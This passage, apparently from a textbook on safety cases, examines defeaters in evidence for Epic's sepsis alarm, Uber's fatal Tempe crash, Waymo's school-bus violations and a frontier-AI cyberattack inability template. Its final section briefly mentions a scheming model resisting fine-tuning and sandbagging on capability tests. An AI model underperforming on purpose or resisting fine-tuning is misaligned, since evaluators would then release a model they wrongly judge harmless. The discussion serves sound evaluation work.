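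Part of the decline occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison suggests that much of the fall in Epic's model came from the harder task and the rest from reliance on clinicians' behaviour, although the two models differ in other ways.

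Removing antibiotics from the inputs would not fully solve the problem, because test orders also reveal that clinicians suspect sepsis. The AUROC was 0.55 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, but 0.49 for those made before the first lactate or blood culture order. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites a study of health records in which the timing of the order was more informative to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests.

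This doubt is the defeater "unless the score rises only after a clinician has begun to act", and it undercuts the inference from accuracy to early warning. The AUROC of 0.87 may be correct, but it measures something that doesn't help the patient.

### The same patients in training and testing

Leakage between datasets is a different fault. In the camera examples, neighbouring video frames caused it. Here, the datasets share patients or nearly identical records, which the model can memorise during training.

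Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the cases in a test set also occur in the training set. The model makes errors on 0.1% of these and on 5% of new cases. The developers will report an error rate of

$$0.30 \times 0.1\% + 0.70 \times 5\% \approx 3.5\%$$

The model's error rate on new patients will be 5%. If the hospital's limit is 4%, the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use. Once the developers know which cases overlap, they can drop them from the test set and recalculate the error, which gives the correct 5%.

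Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies. In the 2021 Michigan study, 27,697 patients accounted for 38,455 stays, so 28% of the stays were return visits. Splitting such records at random by stay would put many patients in both the training and test data, and records from the same patient often share diagnoses, medicines and habits of documentation. Splitting by patient keeps each patient in one set, and taking the test data from a later period also shows whether the model still works as practice changes.

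Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) brings together reviews of published research in many fields. It lists leakage in 48 of 71 papers in a review of clinical epidemiology, 21 of 24 in a medical review, and 11 of 58 in a software engineering review. The proportions vary too much to give a general rate, but they show that peer review does not reliably catch leakage.

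The two kinds of leakage need different checks. Testing at a hospital that supplied no training data exposes leakage between datasets, because the model can't have memorized that hospital's patients. Epic's three development sites did not include Michigan, so this kind of leakage cannot explain the AUROC of 0.87 there. Testing at a new hospital does not expose leakage through inputs, because doctors there also order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. To detect it, someone has to compare the time of each prediction with the time of the orders.

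### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can fit it to their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four US health systems.

The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The direct comparison matters because these figures include emergency patients, whereas the 2021 study covered only hospital stays. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

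Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. They report that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. They found that AUROC did not fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it was 0.75 before the first lactate order, compared with 0.89 overall. The inputs still include medicines that patients have received, so the evidence that leakage is now a smaller problem comes from these measurements, not from the design. A hospital that trains its own copy should therefore repeat them.

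The overall AUROC of 0.89 also depends on which patients are included. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without admission. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are comparatively easy to tell apart from patients who did. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, so 0.89 overstates how well the alarm will work for a hospital that wants it for its wards.

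Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who had no blood count and developed sepsis within that hour. In Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. They chose an alert threshold that detects 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients get no useful warning, the alarm detects 0.70 × 60%, or 42%, of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

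That threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital cannot copy another's setting. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The results look worse for individual predictions, which matter to a nurse who has to respond to each alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers evaluate such models only per patient. In the four health systems, clinicians would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeated alerts reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate.

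Neither evaluation tested whether patients live longer, which is the third and last step of the argument. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study of Epic's model that suggests an improvement. It found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after the alarm was introduced, but it identified cases by billing codes, and greater attention to sepsis may have added milder cases to the count. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner with the model. The third step therefore has little support, even for a hospital where the new version predicts well.

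By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### The definition of sepsis as a proxy

Every figure so far depends on a label that records which patients had sepsis and when it began. No blood test can establish either, so the label is a proxy. As with loosely drawn boxes around pedestrians, the model learns any mistakes in the labels, and a test that uses the same kind of label counts those mistakes as correct.

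For the first version, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. University of Michigan IHPI quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the 2021 study, describing the target as "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". This label rewards a model for imitating clinicians, including their delays and omissions. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought the company had measured something imprecise that matters less to patients.

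Better definitions exist, but they conflict. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same patients and risk scores.

| Definition | Main use | Visits that count as sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, but its AUROC was highest under SEP-1. A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures. The safety argument needs to use the definition that best matches the patients whom earlier treatment would help, and justify that choice.

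Sepsis-3, as Wong, Currey and colleagues applied it, requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as not having had it. If the alarm flags this patient, the evaluation records a false alarm, although an alert is most valuable when nobody is treating the patient. The studies therefore cannot show whether the alarm finds the cases that clinicians miss completely. Physicians could find some of these cases by reviewing records, but this would be slow for hundreds of thousands of visits.

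The recorded start of sepsis is also doubtful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to begin antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under Sepsis-3. At two of the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, the median warning time before onset was shorter, at 1.9 and 4.2 hours. The comparison is rough because the patients were different, but an alert can evidently come before the labelled onset and still be later than doctors would have started antibiotics.

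### Three kinds of distribution shift

Even with a good label and no leakage, a model can fail when the patients change. Let $x$ be the information in a patient's record, and let $y$ indicate whether the patient develops sepsis. Statisticians distinguish three ways the data during use can differ from the data during development.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
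| In inputs (covariate shift) | $\Pr(x)$ | $\Pr(y \mid x)$ | The hospital admits more elderly patients, but a given record still implies the same risk |
| In outcome frequency (label shift) | $\Pr(y)$ | $\Pr(x \mid y)$ | Better wound care makes sepsis rarer, but patients who develop it have the same symptoms as before |
| In the relation between them (concept shift) | $\Pr(y \mid x)$ | Possibly nothing | A new virus causes fever in many patients who do not have sepsis |

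A shift in inputs is harmless if the model works equally well for all patients, but harmful if the hospital now admits more patients for whom the model works badly. The remedy is to measure the model's performance for each patient group, as with day and night scenes in the pedestrian example.

A change in how common sepsis is can make the alerts much less reliable without affecting the AUROC. In the 2021 study, the alarm flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of the others, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. If sepsis became half as common and nothing else changed, about 6% of flagged patients would have it. The AUROC would remain at 0.63 because it measures how often a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, which doesn't depend on how common sepsis is.

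Real hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, describes a study of more than 800,000 visits at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A higher rate of sepsis cannot by itself explain weaker discrimination, so the patients probably differed too. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill.

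The pandemic brought the most abrupt change in patients. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. They attribute the alerts to this change, which altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

In an invented example, a ward has 100 patients with fever before the pandemic, 20 of whom have bacterial sepsis. Then 300 patients with Covid-19 arrive, all with fever and none with bacterial sepsis. The share of feverish patients with bacterial sepsis falls from 20% to 5%, but the model still gives fever its old weight. Fever has also become more common and sepsis rarer among all patients, so all three quantities in the table have changed.

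Kamran and colleagues note that in earlier research, the Epic model ranked patients with Covid-19 about as well as those without it, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. If the scores of all Covid-19 patients rise together, their ranking stays the same, but more of them cross the alert threshold. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC within each group could therefore have missed the problem. A daily count of alerts would have revealed it sooner, without the hospital first having to establish who had sepsis.

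Changes in what people do can have the same effect as changes in patients. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues describe how new US billing codes and payment categories led to a 2.8-fold increase in recorded severe sepsis almost overnight. For a model whose labels came from billing codes, the outcome frequency would have shifted suddenly, regardless of any change in patients' health. Leakage through inputs also makes a model more vulnerable to distribution shift. Finlayson and colleagues warn about order sets, which let a doctor request several tests with one instruction. If a hospital adds lactate to a routine set, an order for it no longer implies suspicion of sepsis, and a model that treats it as a warning sign will overestimate the risk.

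The alarm can itself cause a shift. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so a false alarm can be recorded as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. The effect was probably limited, because they found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new version, and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old one. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians its scores.

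### Which doubts the guidance for hospitals would have raised

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* is a hospital supplement to AMLAS, the six-stage method behind SMIRK's safety case. It was last edited in February 2023 and came too late for the first version of the Epic model. The table covers what a team that followed the guidance would have noticed before switching on the alarm.

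| Defeater | Relevant advice | Would the team have raised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the alarm misses most cases or alerts too often | Justify each metric and the balance between missed cases and false alarms | Yes |
| Unless new patients or diseases make the alerts unreliable | Set a requirement for data drift and agree who monitors the model | Yes |
| Unless alerts come after treatment has begun | Search for hazards with prompts such as "late", and include clinicians | Probably |
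| Unless the label misrepresents who had sepsis and when | Have clinicians judge the data's accuracy, and look for bias in historic records | Only if someone thought to question the label |
| Unless the inputs reveal that clinicians suspect sepsis | None | No |
| Unless the same patients are in the training and test sets | None in the supplement | Not from the supplement |

NHS Digital is strongest on deployment. It warns that populations vary and diseases evolve, and asks the manufacturer and the hospital to agree on monitoring, with a fallback ready if the model deteriorates. A team following this advice could not have predicted the pandemic, but it could have had a procedure for switching the alarm off. The definition of data drift is less helpful because it covers only changes in distribution between training and live data. A team using it might compare only ages and blood results, and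 so miss a change in what a fever implies.

The prompt "late" comes from established techniques for finding hazards, in which a team goes through each output and asks what happens if it is wrong, missing or late. A nurse would probably say that a late sepsis alert is useless, which would give the team a reason to measure how early the alerts are. The team still wouldn't learn that late predictions had raised the developer's accuracy figure, because that problem lies in how the model was tested rather than in what happens on the ward.

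NHS Digital does not mention either form of leakage. The main AMLAS method partly covers leakage between datasets, because its verification stage requires data that the developers never saw. The supplement's advice on data does not cover where each input comes from or how the outcome is defined. The closest it comes is a warning that staff, software and changing procedures all leave biases in historic records, but this warning is mainly about unfairness to groups of patients.

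A hospital could also ask whether the person who entered each input could already have suspected sepsis, and which patients with sepsis the label counts as healthy. It can investigate the first question even if the supplier keeps the model secret, because the method of Kamran and colleagues needs only the risk scores, the times of the orders and a record of who developed sepsis. To answer the second, clinicians would need to read a sample of records from untreated patients.

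## Automated cars on public roads: situations the evidence left out

The usual safety argument for automated cars is that they have driven many miles with few crashes, so they are safe enough to keep driving. This argument is hard to sustain on public roads, where cars meet situations that nobody listed in advance. Two incidents in the United States illustrate the problem, one with a test vehicle in 2018 and one with a commercial service in 2025 and 2026.

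### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them.

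Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph, but the software misidentified her. Investigators reconstructed how it classified her in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
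| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted each object's movement from its classification. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. Each time the classification changed, it also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

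Recognising her as a pedestrian would probably not have been enough either, because the software was designed on the assumption that pedestrians cross only near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

A car that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 28 metres to stop from 44 mph. Uber's car was about 51 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, and 23 metres away at 1.2 seconds. The developers had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to avoid reacting to false alarms, and this used up most of the remaining time. The gap in the software was only part of the explanation. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

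More recordings of people at crosswalks would not have revealed the gap, because the software's assumption holds in all of them. They would only have made the developers more certain of a result that left out everyone who crosses elsewhere. Recordings of people crossing between junctions might not have revealed it either. Herzberg's case would have counted as a success in a test that scores detection, because the radar detected her at 110 metres.

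Someone could find the gap only by questioning the assumption or by testing whether the whole car brakes for a person who crosses away from a crosswalk. The defeater, "unless people cross where there is no crosswalk", undercuts the step from reliable detection to safe driving, and people can think of it without any data.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm that occurs although no part has broken. The cause may be an incomplete specification, limits of the sensors and software, or foreseeable misuse. The standard classifies situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

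| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person crosses at a crosswalk and the car yields | Thick fog blinds the camera, and the developers have established this |
| Unknown | An unusual vehicle that nobody listed, but which the car handles well | A person crosses away from a crosswalk, and the design does not allow for it |

"Known" refers to the developers' analysis, not to common knowledge. Everyone at Uber presumably knew that people jaywalk, but the design did not account for it.

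For a known hazard, developers can improve the system or exclude the situation from its operating domain, and then test the result. They have to search for unknown hazards, for example with long drives on varied roads, randomised simulations and studies of past accidents. They can never finish this search, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Most of the camera-sensor defeaters that a team could reduce but not remove concern unknown hazards.

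A situation can also change class when the developers change the software, even if nothing on the road changes, as happened with school buses.

### Waymo cars and school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers have to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car operated by Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. A media report led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, to open an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* describes the investigation.

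Waymo gave its own explanation in the recall notice it filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. These features caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

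Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rising rate of such events found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a correction early, and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this period.

The violations continued. Austin's school district had counted at least two dozen by late January 2026, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

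The best-documented case after the update had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

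Waymo's November correction stops the car from giving priority to keeping out of the way. This removes one reason to doubt the claim that matters to a child, that the car stays put until the bus has finished. The claim could still fail if a person gives a wrong answer, which the correction can't protect against.

The car's question also suggests that its software had low confidence in its reading of the signals. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo had met with the school district in December to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions".

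The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Audacy reports that the investigation now includes another event in Austin, on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 cars. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

The correction may still have reduced the rate of violations. If, to use invented figures, ten violations happened in the two months before it and twelve in the four months after, most came afterwards even though the monthly rate fell from five to three. A growing fleet would also raise the later count. But Waymo had presented the correction as a remedy, and repeated violations are good evidence against the claim that the cars now stay stopped, whatever happened to the rate.

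### The crash comparison with human drivers

Over the same period, Waymo published unusually detailed evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers do. Its safety web page, updated with data to June 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The figures below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
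| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's crash data come from the reports that companies have to file with NHTSA. For human drivers, its researchers use police-reported crashes and official mileage from the same counties, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. They also adjust the human rate for injury crashes not reported to the police. They can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. The human rate covers all drivers on these roads, including drunk drivers and people in old cars.

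An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, but the difference was smaller. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few data. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall.

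The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the study period included no freeway driving and that automated cars often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. Neither limitation seems large enough to account for the result.

The two studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operated, but they contain almost no evidence about how the cars behave around school buses. None of the violations that led to the recall caused a collision, so crash rates don't include them. The independent study's data also end in 2024, before the faulty release.

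### How a good average hides a bad situation

The overall rate of injury crashes is a sum over situations. Let $\lambda_s$ be the number of times a car meets situation $s$ per million miles, and $h_s$ the probability that such a meeting ends in an injury crash. Then

$$R = \sum_s \lambda_s h_s$$

Suppose that a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus 1,000 times per million miles, that in the worst case it drives past every time, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures someone (both figures are invented). These passes would add 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. If Waymo's present rate of 0.67 includes no such crashes, the total would be 0.77, which is still 80% below the human rate. A fleet that never stopped for school buses could therefore have almost the same overall result as one that always did.

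The defeater for the argument from miles driven is "unless the cars fail regularly in a situation too rare to affect the average". It undercuts the inference from the crash rate to safety, though the crash rate itself may be correct. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the related criticism that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases.

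School buses are one example among several. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of Waymo's software because a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo issued two more recalls in November, one over cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where a person directs traffic (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after cars had driven into active construction zones, and the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. The crash comparison could not have addressed the freeway problems because it excludes freeways.

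Waymo has a reasonable reply on school buses. CBS News quotes its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. In the 12 January incident, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's.

Comparing two dozen violations with 10,000 requires the number of encounters on each side, because people drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo does. Even if Waymo's rate is lower, its failures differ from human ones because a software fault is present in every car that runs the release, whereas a careless driver endangers people at one bus stop at a time. But one correction can remove the fault from all those cars within days.

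Waymo also does not claim that low crash rates prove its cars safe enough. It calls the crash-rate comparison a "retrospective validation" and leaves the question of acceptable risk to its safety case. Before each release, the company checks the software against its approval guidelines. Part of this check compares the software's collision avoidance with that of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. The defeater therefore applies mainly to people who cite the crash rates as proof that the cars are safe enough.

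### What a software change does to old evidence

Crash statistics accumulate over years, during which the software changes many times. Waymo's 271.3 million miles include miles driven before the faulty release, with it, and after the correction, so the whole record cannot be credited to any single version.

The August release shows how a change in one function can invalidate evidence about another. The existing features for keeping out of the way had worked acceptably around school buses before the release, which changed the predictions they depended on. A reviewer who checked only whether anyone had altered the school bus behaviour could have found no change and kept all the old evidence.

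The correction raises the same difficulty. It makes the car less likely to move out of a priority vehicle's way near a stopped school bus, so earlier evidence that the cars clear the way for ambulances may no longer apply when an ambulance comes up behind while a bus is loading. The problem may be small or nonexistent, but someone has to check.

After an update, a more practical approach than discarding all earlier evidence is to list the claims that depend on the changed function, directly or through its outputs, and repeat the tests for those. For school buses, a team could replay recorded encounters with the new software in simulation, then watch real encounters closely after the release. The evidence for the other claims can stay, along with the defeater "unless the change affects this behaviour in a way that nobody traced". Discarding everything would be the strict answer, as it is when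 a developer retrains a camera model after a run of failure-free tests, but it would make a large record of driving useless, even for functions that the update does not touch.

A developer can also narrow the claim. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while the district's buses were operating, which would have removed the situation from the operating domain until the company had evidence that the correction worked. According to CBS News, the district said Waymo refused.

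### Indicators that test a claim in service

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and calls for the developer to keep testing that case after the product is in use. The developer does this with safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or its support has failed, and the developer has to find out why. A general performance figure such as crashes per million miles becomes an indicator only when someone connects it to a claim and sets a threshold.

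For school buses, the claim might be "the car moves off too early in at most one of 10,000 encounters". Suppose the fleet has 10,000 encounters a week, and the developer raises an alarm at five or more early departures in a week. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the expected number is one, and the Poisson distribution gives

$$\Pr(N \ge 5) = 1 - e^{-1}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{1}{k!} \approx 0.4\%$$

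A false alarm would then occur about once in five years. If a new release made early departures four times as common, the chance of an alarm would be 37% each week, so the developer would notice after about three weeks on average, without a car having to hit a child first.

Such an indicator acts as a standing defeater. The team writes down in advance "unless the cars move off early in more than one of 10,000 encounters", and checks this doubt against fleet data every week. While the rate stays within the limit, the doubt remains in the safety case as a residual doubt with some evidence against it. If the rate exceeds the limit, the doubt becomes a rebutting defeater. The indicator therefore reopens the question automatically, whereas an ordinary defeater dismissed before release tends to stay dismissed even when a later update has removed the grounds for dismissing it.

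Waymo found the fault in October 2025 in much the same way, while its engineers were investigating an increased rate of events. A safety case should also state what happens to the cars while the developer investigates. Waymo's cars kept driving, and the 12 citations Waymo linked to the fault run up to 14 November.

Some indicators can reveal hazards that nobody has listed. In the Tempe case, the developer could have counted how often the software reclassified an object several times within a few seconds, or how often something entered the car's path less than two seconds after the software predicted it would not. Neither count requires anyone to think of jaywalkers. High counts would have undermined the claim that the software predicts movement reliably, perhaps long before a fatal crash.

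An indicator is itself a proxy metric. If a car does not recognise a school bus, its own log may record an uneventful drive, so the count needs a second source, such as the cameras on the buses in Austin. Waymo said in November that it had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. The number of early departures per 10,000 encounters, counted from the bus cameras and reported for each software release, would be much better evidence.

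## The claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks

Unlike developers of an automated car, who have to show that it does its job well, developers of a general-purpose AI model sometimes have to show that it does a task too badly to cause a certain harm. They use this inability claim to justify releasing the model even though some users will try to misuse it. A test that underrates the model is therefore dangerous, because it could lead them to release a model that can cause the harm.

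*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. The paper came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). It contrasts inability arguments with control and trustworthiness arguments, which both start from the premise that the model has the capability. A control argument relies on safeguards to prevent harm, while a trustworthiness argument relies on the model to behave well consistently.

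Inability is the easiest of these to argue, and in 2024 developers relied on it for most of their models, often without stating it explicitly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests dividing the claim into "red lines", each a specific capability that the model must not have.

### From the top claim to a test score

The template's top claim about cyberattacks is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues don't set a numerical limit for "unacceptable" because nobody can yet reliably compare test results for such models with one.

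The template then divides attacks into conventional ones, which use techniques already seen in practice, and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This half of the argument is a promise to react in time, and a low test score does little to support it.

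For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The attacker might be a data analyst who has no security training but has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The AI model gives "uplift" if it lets this person perform as well as someone on a higher tier, such as a security apprentice with one to three years of experience.

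The developer has to test at least the easiest scenarios. If the model cannot enable those, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely to enable harder ones. This inference assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models. A model that is poor at beginners' work but good at some specialist task would pass the test and still be dangerous.

Evaluators can't test the model on a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must retrieve a hidden string of text from a practice system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another exploiting them. For each set, the developer establishes how well an apprentice does without the model, ideally by experiment.

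Finally, the evaluators run the tests. The model may work alone, with a person who helps when it gets stuck, or as an assistant to volunteers whose results are compared with those of people working without it. The argument ultimately rests on a statement such as "the model did not score higher than an apprentice".

### The defeaters that the template lists

Goemans and colleagues name eight defeaters.

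| Part of the argument | Defeater | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks | Unless a new kind of attack does its damage before monitoring catches it | Not worked out |
| Novel attacks | Unless commercial pressure stops the developer from withdrawing the model | Not worked out |
| Risk models | Unless relevant methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
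| Proxy tasks | Unless evaluators choose tasks that the model does badly | Have outsiders validate the choice |
| Proxy tasks | Unless combined scores hide what the model can do | The same |
| Elicitation | Unless other people enhance the model in ways the evaluators do not know about | Set a cautious limit for the score |
| Elicitation | Unless attackers have better data for training the model | The same |
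| Elicitation | Unless a scheming model resists fine-tuning after a sudden jump in capability | Watch how capability grows across related models |

None of the proposed answers lets a team rule out a defeater completely. With biased task choice, for example, evaluators under pressure to approve a release can favour difficult tasks from among many defensible ones without lying about any result. An outside reviewer can object to a particular choice but cannot easily show what a neutral choice would have been.

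A combined score can hide a model's high success rate on one type of weakness. Suppose a model solves 90% of the challenges about one type and 15% of all others. If that type makes up a fifth of the test, the combined score is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%. A developer may find 30% reassuring, but an attacker can look for targets with that weakness. A model that finds weaknesses but cannot exploit them is also useful to someone who has another tool for exploiting them.

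Scores that record only success or failure also lose information. On a task with 32 steps, a model that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails at the first. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass rates of this kind. It also found that 81% cover only known, predefined risks and just two benchmarks explore entirely unforeseen ones, so they provide little support for the template's branch on novel attacks.

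### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. Testers can improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model work through a task in many steps. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task done well. Goemans and colleagues point out that such additions can dramatically improve results.

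How hard testers should try depends on the attacker in the risk model. Simple prompts may be enough if the attacker is unskilled. Under the template, testers considering a skilled attacker should use the best known methods and continue until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. They should also follow public rankings of AI systems to learn what enhancements other people are using.

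Even careful testers have limited time, whereas users can experiment with a released model for years. Some users will also keep their improvements secret. A state may have, for training the model, a private collection of software weaknesses that no outside tester can match.

The template addresses both problems with a cautious limit. If apprentices score 50%, for instance, the developer might require the model to score below 35%. The claim then depends on nobody being able to raise the model's score by 15 points, which needs its own evidence, such as tests of earlier models before and after enhancement. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is a separate threat that matters most for arguments about scheming.

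### Why 95% confidence needs 99.3% in each part

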